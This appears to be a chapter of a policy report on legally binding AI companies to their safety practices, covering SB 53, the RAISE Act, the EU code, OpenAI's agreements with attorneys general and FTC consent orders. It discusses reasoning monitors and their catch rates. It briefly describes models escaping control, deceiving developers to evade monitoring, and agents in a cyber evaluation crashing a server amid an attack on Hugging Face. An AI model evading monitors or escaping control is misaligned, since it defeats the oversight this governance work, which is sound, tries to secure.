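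The company should keep monitoring, because a less effective monitor still catches something, and reading text that the model produces anyway requires fairly few resources. It should also report the decline, add another safeguard and restrict what the model can do until the two safeguards together work well enough. A ratchet on the monitoring would do little harm here, because the company would have good reason to continue anyway. The objection would be much stronger if the monitoring became useless, or if it used staff and computing power that a better safeguard needed.

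There is also a case for requiring the company to keep using the older model. Whether a model's reasoning is readable depends partly on how its developer builds and trains it. If the company chose a design for its speed or lower cost, and that design made monitoring harder, an exemption would reward the company for weakening its own safeguard. The water rule has a sensible test for this. It excuses a plant for events outside its control, or for equipment that falls short despite proper operation, and a company that knowingly made its model unreadable would meet neither condition.

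### The equivalence clause

The usual reply to the objection is an equivalence clause, which lets a party replace a bound measure with another that protects at least as well. One of EPA's examples comes close to this. A plant has a limit on the overall toxicity of its waste and finds that a single pollutant causes the toxicity. If its data show that a limit on that pollutant would keep the river within all its standards, the regulator can probably replace the toxicity limit with the pollutant limit. EPA adds that the regulator might still have the plant monitor overall toxicity in case another source appears.

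The model standstill clause for outside testing had one sentence on replacing a measure. A fuller version, which could accompany a ratchet, might read:

> A developer may replace or reduce a bound measure only with the regulator's approval. The developer must show that the new arrangement, used with its current models, protects at least as well as the bound measure did when it became binding. Independent testers shall run the comparison and send the results to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The regulator shall decide within 60 days and publish its reasons. Until it approves a change, the bound measure stays in force. If a measure loses its effect for reasons outside the developer's control, the regulator may grant an exemption for up to 90 days, on conditions that make up for the lost protection. It may renew the exemption once.

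The burden of proof is on the developer because it knows its models best and gains from the change. The regulator makes the decision, but it would need its own technical staff. Without them, it would accept the developer's analysis much as the court in New Mexico accepted EPA's.

"When it became binding" may be the most important phrase in the clause. For example, testers might stage misbehaviour in 200 tasks. When the practice becomes binding, the monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 180 cases, or 90%. With the company's next model, it catches only 140, or 70%. If a replacement had to match only the old monitor's current performance, one that caught 141 would qualify, and the company could lock in the decline. Under this clause, the company has to reach 180 again.

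Suppose the company proposes to add a monitor that checks the model's actions, such as the files it opens and the commands it runs, but not its reasoning. Alone, this monitor catches 150 of the 200 cases, so it misses 25%, while the existing monitor misses 30%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 7.5% of cases (30% of 25%), and together they would catch 185. But the two monitors may well miss the same cases. If testers find that together they catch only 166, that is 14 short of the 180 needed, and the regulator should refuse to treat the combination as equivalent.

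The testers also have to compare false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything would catch all 200 cases but be useless. They also need enough tasks. With only 20, the old arrangement might catch 18 cases and the new one 17, and the regulator could conclude almost nothing from the difference. A company should not be able to pass by running a test too small to reveal a difference. Drug regulators deal with this by requiring evidence that a substitute is not worse than the existing treatment by more than a margin fixed in advance, and an AI regulator could do the same.

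With 166 cases caught, the company could apply for the 90-day exemption, provided its own design choices had not caused the problem. It would keep both monitors running, and the regulator might limit the model to tasks without internet access or require a person to approve risky actions. If the company still could not reach 180 after a renewal, it would have to withdraw the model from the uses the measure covers. The water rule is more lenient, because it allows a limit to be relaxed to what a properly run plant achieves. For AI, that would be reasonable only above a fixed floor, since each new model could otherwise lower the accepted level further.

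Temporary exemptions need a short time limit because they tend to last. The New Mexico sewage plant's 2012 permit set its final nitrogen limit at 18.9 pounds a day but allowed between 90.1 and 135.2 pounds, depending on the water temperature, while the plant adopted new technology. Those interim limits ran until the day before the permit expired. The next permit set the limit at 37.8 pounds. A five-year exemption would outlast several generations of AI models.

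### Practices that are still being tried out

An equivalence clause works only if someone can measure how well the existing practice protects, and nobody can do that yet for embedded evaluators. An automatic ratchet would turn every feature of OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research into a minimum before anyone knew which features mattered. Their next agreement would need at least six people for at least four months, as the first one did, even if the pilot showed that three people with access to more systems would find more problems.

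Under a scheduled review, the company reports what it tried and what the evaluators found, and after a year the regulator decides which terms to make binding. The regulator can accept a smaller team in exchange for more access. An automatic ratchet can't allow that trade because it treats every reduction as a breach.

The disadvantage is that the regulator may postpone the review, or a company may keep calling its practice a pilot to avoid a binding rule. The law should therefore limit how long a practice can count as a trial. When that period ends, the regulator should have to make the practice binding, make a changed version binding, or publish its reasons for doing neither. If it misses the deadline, the terms of the latest trial should become a standstill until it decides.

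Automatic ratchets are better suited to practices where more is clearly better and a retreat would be hard to justify. The share of new models that a company submits to outside testing is a good candidate. A company that has gone from testing half its models to testing all of them has little reason to go back, but it may have good reasons to change the number of days allowed for testing, the size of the team or the way it monitors a model.

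## Statutes and codes that hold companies to their own safety plans

California's SB 53, the first US state law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers may rewrite their frameworks at any time, so the law contains neither a standstill nor a ratchet. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union has combined a voluntary code with legal duties that companies cannot rewrite.

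### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September of that year, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but added that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It therefore made the practice compulsory.

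SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Only large developers need a framework. A start-up with little revenue that trains one such model must still publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face a fine under SB 53 for breaking these rules.

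Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

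The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on those tests;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
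- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight;
- adopting national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures.

The legislature chose the subjects a safety plan must cover but let each company set its own level of protection. A developer that promises outside testers three weeks with the finished model would probably satisfy the law, and so would one that writes that it consults outside experts when it sees fit.

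A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results, how far third parties were involved, and the other steps it took to carry out the framework. The developer's own framework sets out which modifications are substantial enough to require a report, so the developer has some room to release updates without one.

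California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval for the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could write that its rivals had shortened their testing. The ban on misleading statements might apply if this were untrue, but a bad reason would satisfy the law as long as it was true.

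### A company that skips its testing and then deletes the promise

Suppose an invented large developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new frontier model for at least three weeks before release. In 2027 the company does the following:

| Date | What the company does | Does it breach SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Releases a new model that no outsider has tested | Yes | It did not comply with its own framework |
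| 1 June | States in its transparency report that it followed the framework in full | Yes, unless it reasonably believed this | The statement about its compliance is false |
| 10 June | Replaces the promise with "we consult outside experts where appropriate" | No | It may change its framework |
| 5 July | Publishes the new version with a reason | No | It is 25 days after the change |
| 1 September | Releases a second model that no outsider has tested, and reports this truthfully | No | The new framework promises no particular testing |

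The change on 10 June does not undo the breach on 1 June, because the old promise was in force when the company released the model. The company would have avoided the second breach in the table if it had published an honest transparency report, but that report would also have given the Attorney General the evidence for the first.

The company can't simply delete the passage, because the law requires the framework to address third parties and penalises a company that fails to publish a compliant document. A vague sentence on the subject is enough, though. A court might doubt that "We never use outside experts" describes an approach to using them, but the law sets no minimum amount of testing.

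A better-advised company would change the promise before breaking it. It could drop the promise on 31 May, release the model on 1 June and publish the change on 30 June, the last of the 30 days allowed. SB 53 does not specify which version applies in the meantime. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with its published framework, which until 30 June would be the old one. The company would reply that the law allows it to publish a change after making it. Its transparency report of 1 June would still have to disclose that no outsider was involved. A simple amendment preventing changes from taking effect until 30 days after publication would settle the question.

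Even with that amendment, the release on 1 September would be legal. But a company whose Schedule specified three weeks would breach the model standstill clause, whatever commitments its current framework contained.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the amendments brought it closer to California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also maintain a framework and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

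The larger difference is that New York has assigned officials to read the plans, while SB 53 assigns nobody to review them routinely. New York has set up an office called DIGIT within its financial regulator. The office can write rules, registers large developers and receives their risk assessments every quarter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review the plans. Reviewers can point out that a plan is weak, but a company can weaken its plan without the office's approval. According to the governor's statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements. New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

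Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It contains similar duties and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. An auditor who compared the invented company's conduct with its framework would discover the missing test in June even if the company did not disclose it. The auditor would have to pass the September release, because the framework no longer included a commitment to run the test by then.

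California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors, but no developer has to engage one or undergo an audit to operate in the state, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The law requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risks. They may take payment at market rates from the company they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result.

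A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that each audit report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to the Attorney General to investigate. Companies have one modest reason to volunteer for an audit: if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Newsom has moved the deadline for publishing the state's criteria for verifiers from January 2028 to May 2027.

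### The EU's code and the duties behind it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties directly on companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These companies must red-team and otherwise evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties.

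Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the act and show the Commission by other means that it does. A company that left the code would lose its most convenient evidence of compliance but would keep all its legal obligations. A company that abandons the White House Accord is left with no such obligations.

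The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework, decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, give the framework to the Commission's AI Office and record how and why it changes. Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

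If the hypothetical company had signed the code and neither exception applied, rewriting its framework would not have excused the September release. A company that has not signed the code has more freedom, because the act requires it to evaluate the model itself but does not require an outside evaluation.

The EU has no standstill clause either. A signatory that gave testers three weeks could give the next testers two, as long as the evaluation was still good enough. The act refers to methods that reflect the "state of the art", so the standard can rise without new legislation as methods improve. A company may therefore be bound by progress across the field, though not by its own improvements. The Commission has to judge what the state of the art is, which brings all the difficulties of a broad baseline.

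| Law or code | Fixed minimum | Bar on weakening | Outside check | Enforcer | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Ten subjects, but no level of safety | None; the company must publish changes and reasons | None required; the company describes its approach | Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | None | State office and research centre review frameworks | Attorney General and DIGIT | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
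| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Independent compliance audits | State authorities | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers | None | Optional audits | State agency, over the verifiers only | Signed; criteria for verifiers due by May 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risk | None, but no change may breach the act | Outside evaluation for signatories, with exceptions | European Commission | In force; under the act's timetable, fines possible since August 2026 |

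### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. As of the start of December 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law.

President Trump has tried to restrain the states without a federal statute. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the administration published a four-page framework for legislation, which does not itself pre-empt any state law, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

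In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies build AI, in exchange for national duties on large developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers would publish a framework and hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether they followed it. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. These checks would be much stronger than California's, but they would still measure each company against its own plan.

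The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would regulate federally what the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced this bar with a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would survive.

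If Congress required two weeks of outside testing and California required three, California's third week would stay in force if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A ceiling would give companies one set of rules, but states would have to wait for Congress to act whenever those rules turned out to be too weak.

At a December debate, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers of the CCIA, a technology trade group, replied that conflicting definitions and duties burden companies that operate nationally, especially small ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without weakening those protections.

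The FRONTIER Act was still in the House at the end of November 2026, and nobody had released the full revised text. Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that many voters cared about AI but that it is unclear what the new majority will do about it.

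### The case for letting companies write the plan

Supporters of SB 53 value the evidence it could produce. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe its transparency measures as "evidence-generating" and say companies can fill in its requirements as they establish best practices. Because every large developer has to address the same ten subjects, legislators can compare their answers, see which promises companies have managed to keep, and use that evidence to write a better compulsory standard.

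The design also lets companies replace measures that stop working. If a developer finds a better safeguard than monitoring its model's written reasoning, SB 53 lets it switch immediately and explain the change within 30 days, whereas an equivalence clause would require the regulator's approval first. However, a company can switch to a worse safeguard just as quickly.

Complying should cost little for a company that already has a framework, and the revenue threshold spares small companies from writing one. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) objects that large companies can afford to comply with a maze of state laws while start-ups cannot. The low cost and the threshold answer much of this objection, though it is stronger where state rules differ, as with the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines. The CCIA has estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit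 the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But the estimate covers all state AI laws and depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI, so it is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53.

SB 53's light design also had a political reason. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left the audits out of SB 53. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he said audits might return under the next governor.

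### The case against it

Because there is no minimum, a company's legal exposure grows with its promises. A developer that promises three weeks of testing and does two is in breach, but a competitor that promises nothing specific and does no testing is not. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) credits SB 53 with having "established baseline requirements". Those requirements are a baseline for disclosure, and a company can meet them by describing very little testing in detail.

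A weak safety plan may give a company little legal protection after something goes wrong, because SB 53 leaves other laws in force. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, it relied on a law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Publicity may also discourage weak plans, since a company must disclose each time it weakens its plan and give a reason. This is a weaker safeguard, because a customer who notices the change cannot sue under SB 53.

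Critics also object that nobody systematically checks what companies report. The Attorney General will learn that a company skipped its outside testing only if the company, a tester or an employee reveals it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework". Jackson (2025) reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that California's expert group urged outside risk evaluations in June 2025, partly because developers do not always volunteer information about their testing and security.

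In place of an inspector, SB 53 penalises false statements and forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report violations, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed that the testers never came would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The reporting rules can also miss serious events. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company, the incident might meet neither definition. Newsom's September order asked for ways to extend reporting to such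 cases, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Compulsory audits would close part of this gap, but Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies because they want to keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a group of experts advising Newsom has suggested that state officials address this by assigning auditors to companies.

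In its report, which the state released on 18 November, the group accepts both main criticisms. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the group's central proposal is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent organisations should verify compliance throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The group also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting officials order an emergency shutdown.

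If the law required at least two weeks of outside testing, for example, the hypothetical company could still cut its promise from three weeks to two, but it could not release the September model untested. None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, though his promise does not mention minimum standards.

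## Agreements with regulators and promises enforced by consumer law

Two months before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI made a safety practice binding by signing an agreement with California's Attorney General. The agreement preserves a board committee's power to stop the release of a model. Regulators can also close a competition case in exchange for binding promises from a company, or sue a company whose public promises turn out to be false. None of this requires a new statute, but the company must need something from a regulator or have said something specific in public.

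### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end that control and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that nonprofit status had made it hard for the company to raise capital and pay its employees in shares.

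Two state attorneys general, California's and Delaware's, could object to OpenAI's plan. California's supervises charitable assets in the state. Delaware's, in the state where OpenAI is incorporated, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after both attorneys general pressed it to, and Delaware then agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI meet a list of commitments. California's terms are in a memorandum of 27 October 2025, which the California Attorney General (2025) published in full.

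Under the new structure, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. A special class of shares, Class N, lets the Foundation appoint the company's directors. These are the clauses of the California memorandum that matter most for safety:

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | Notice it owes if this changes |
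|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, company directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | No period specific to this clause |
| 9 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | A prompt copy of any material amendment to the contract |
| 10 and 14 | The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, and within a year a second director does too | None stated |
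| 11 | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | Advance notice of material changes, with no number of days |
| 12 | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" against risks to teenagers and others | None stated |
| 2, 7 and 19 | The Foundation controls the company while it holds the Class N shares | 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker share rights |

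Delaware's announcement lists most of the same commitments, including the power to halt releases, and requires advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Clause 11 works much like a standstill, because under it the committee "has and will continue to have" this power. The clause doesn't require the committee to use the power, so a committee that approved every model would comply. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for delays twice and had held up other releases by requesting more data.

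The baseline in clause 9 is harder to check. The committee's approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the main description of that practice is a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. California's Attorney General is entitled to see the contract that sets out the right, but the public isn't. The committee's powers also depend on the words "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define precisely.

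Clause 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from its early years. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, points out that this promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind it legally. Because the certificate doesn't include the promise, OpenAI's duty to keep it is much weaker than its duty to publish it.

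### How long the terms last and what a breach would cost

The memorandum has no end date and, under clause 27, ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI can't withdraw from it as it could from the White House Accord. But the clauses on control apply only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which it may decide to give up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control. The Attorney General would then have 21 days to examine the plan and could use experts at the Foundation's expense, but would have no express right to veto it.

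It is less clear what would happen if OpenAI weakened the committee. The Attorney General could argue that any weakening breaches the words "will continue to have". OpenAI could reply that the next sentence, which requires notice of material changes, implies that OpenAI may make such changes. The Attorney General's argument seems strong if OpenAI abolished the committee's power to halt releases, but weaker if it only narrowed the kinds of release the committee reviews. Requiring written consent for changes would have avoided the problem.

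Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, but a judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply. The Attorney General also keeps his ordinary powers over charities, and Not For Private Gain argues that he could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Under Clause 23, the terms apply only to the two parties, so employees, customers and outside testers probably have no right to sue. Delaware's announcement doesn't mention a penalty or an end date.

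Whether the two states won or lost depends on the baseline. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which would have left the nonprofit with no control. But the result is weaker than the old structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business at management level. The mission now takes priority only in decisions on safety and security, and the cap on investors' profits is gone. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the nonprofit's position largely consistent with the status quo, but noted that the same people, apart from Kolter, sat on both boards.

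### The critics' review

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", which mostly meant that nobody had seen evidence of a problem. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, one as partially compliant and one as uncertain. The deadlines for the other two had not arrived. The review did not declare a clear breach of any commitment.

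The most serious doubt concerned clause 8, the duty to consider only the mission. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that the evaluation need not stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The review could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee. These decisions are worrying, but they don't show that a director put profit ahead of safety. To prove a breach of clause 8, the Attorney General would need evidence of what the directors had considered. A rule that halted evaluations after an escape would be far easier to enforce than one about directors' reasons.

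The review also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had staff of its own. Clause 13 requires the company to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the agreement setting out the details is secret.

A third complaint was that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review, accepted that the appointment met the deadline but called it the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Clause 14 refers to a "current" director. If that meant someone already on the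 board in 2025, appointing a newcomer would not have been enough.

In November, after California sued OpenAI over the attack, a spokesman defended the company's wider conduct, saying it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That does not answer the question about the committee, which the Foundation could answer by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed, what it was told about incidents and when it asked for changes.

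### How the EU makes a company's offer binding

Competition authorities have a more formal way to turn an offer into a duty. Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can close a competition case without deciding whether the company broke the law. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The Commission investigates and tells the company, in a preliminary assessment, what worries it.
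2. The company offers commitments to remove those worries.
3. The Commission publishes a summary and gives competitors, customers and others at least a month to comment.
4. If the commitments satisfy the Commission, it makes them binding, usually for a fixed period, and closes the case.

A company that then breaks a commitment can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover and face daily penalties until it complies. The Commission has to prove that the company broke the commitment, but no longer has to prove the original violation. It can also reopen the case if the facts change materially or the company gave it misleading information.

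An agreement spares the company a formal finding against it, which others could use in claims for damages, and gives the Commission a remedy years sooner than a contested case would. But no court tests the Commission's theory first. In the *Alrosa* case of 2010, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company may offer more than the Commission could have ordered. A company that fears a large fine may therefore agree to terms that the law would not have required.

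### Microsoft's browser choice screen

In December 2007 the Norwegian browser maker Opera complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was using its dominance in operating systems to promote its browser, Internet Explorer, by including it in Windows. The Commission sent Microsoft its preliminary view in January 2009 that this broke competition law. That July Microsoft offered to show European users a "choice screen" from which they could install rival browsers. It improved the offer over the following months, and on 16 December the Commission made it binding for five years.

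The commitment was precise. Microsoft had to show the browser choice screen to Windows users in the European Economic Area who had Internet Explorer as their default browser, let computer makers install other browsers, and report to the Commission on its compliance. The screen started to appear in March 2010, and by November people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it.

Microsoft then released a Windows update that left out the browser choice screen. From May 2011 to July 2012, about 15 million users who should have seen the screen did not. Microsoft blamed a technical error, accepted responsibility and cooperated with the investigation. On 6 March 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million, or about €37 for each of those users. The Commission had never before fined a company for breaking a commitment of this kind.

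This breach was much easier to prove than the one alleged against Guatemala. The Commission only had to show that the screen had not appeared and that Microsoft had been at least negligent. It did not need to measure how many users would have chosen another browser. But the lapse lasted fourteen months because the Commission had relied largely on Microsoft to monitor itself. An outside tester who opened a few new computers each month would probably have noticed it much sooner.

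The fine was about 1% of Microsoft's annual revenue, far below the maximum, and the duty expired in December 2014. It is harder to tell whether the screen helped competition much, since people were also moving to Google's Chrome browser and to smartphones for other reasons.

Competition law itself is poorly suited to AI safety, because a company that tests its models less does not necessarily harm competition. But the EU copied the procedure into Article 93 of its AI Act. If a company in talks with the Commission's AI Office offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a developer under scrutiny for weak testing could offer three weeks of outside testing for every new model over the next three years. Once the Commission made that offer binding, the developer could no longer cut the testing to one week by rewriting its framework, as SB 53 would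 allow.

### When a public statement becomes a duty

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead, and it normally presumes that an explicit claim is material.

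This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, even when no statute requires the practice. Suppose a company tells its customers that outside experts test every model for at least three weeks:

| What the company does | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|
| Keeps the statement on its website and releases an untested model | Probably, because the statement is now false |
| Publicly withdraws the statement, then releases an untested model | Probably not, because customers know where they stand |
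| Withdraws the statement after selling one-year subscriptions that relied on it | Possibly, for customers who have already paid |
| Never says anything about outside testing | No, unless its silence makes something else it says misleading |

The second row shows the main weakness. Deception law protects people from false beliefs but does not set a level of safety. Someone who knows that a model is untested may be in more danger than before, even though nobody has misled them.

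The third row is an exception, and it has a precedent. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. The FTC treated this retroactive change as unfair. The principle fits data better than model testing, because a customer hands over information once and can't take it back. An AI company could reasonably argue that its testing promise never applied to a model it had not yet built.

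Materiality could also be a problem. Many safety promises protect people who are not customers, such as the potential victims of a biological weapon. A company could argue that nobody buys a chatbot because of how it protects its model weights. The presumption that explicit claims are material helps the FTC, but a promise on page 20 of a safety framework is a less obvious case than a claim in an advertisement. Vague assurances, such as "we take safety seriously", are hard to prove false.

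Deception law covers more statements than SB 53 does. Not For Private Gain's 2026 review says that OpenAI wrote a separate, narrower framework in May 2026 to comply with California's and the EU's rules. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still promises outside evaluations. If OpenAI ignored the older framework, it might avoid a penalty under SB 53 but could still have violated deception law by misleading the public.

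### Consent orders

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can negotiate a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without an admission of wrongdoing. The order typically lasts 20 years, and each violation of it can cost the company more than $50,000.

One false promise can lead to much wider duties. In 2010 Google used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network called Buzz. According to the FTC, Google's privacy policy had said it would ask before using such information for a new purpose. Google settled in 2011 under an order that prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme, with independent assessments every two years for two decades. Google could not have ended those duties by deleting the old promise. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle claims that it had violated the order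 by tracking users of Apple's Safari browser with certain cookies after telling them it would not. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of its own FTC order.

A similar order could require an AI company that had lied about outside testing to undergo that testing for 20 years. The company could then no longer withdraw its promise. But the FTC can cancel its orders. In December 2025 it set aside a year-old order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, because it considered the order a burden on innovation.

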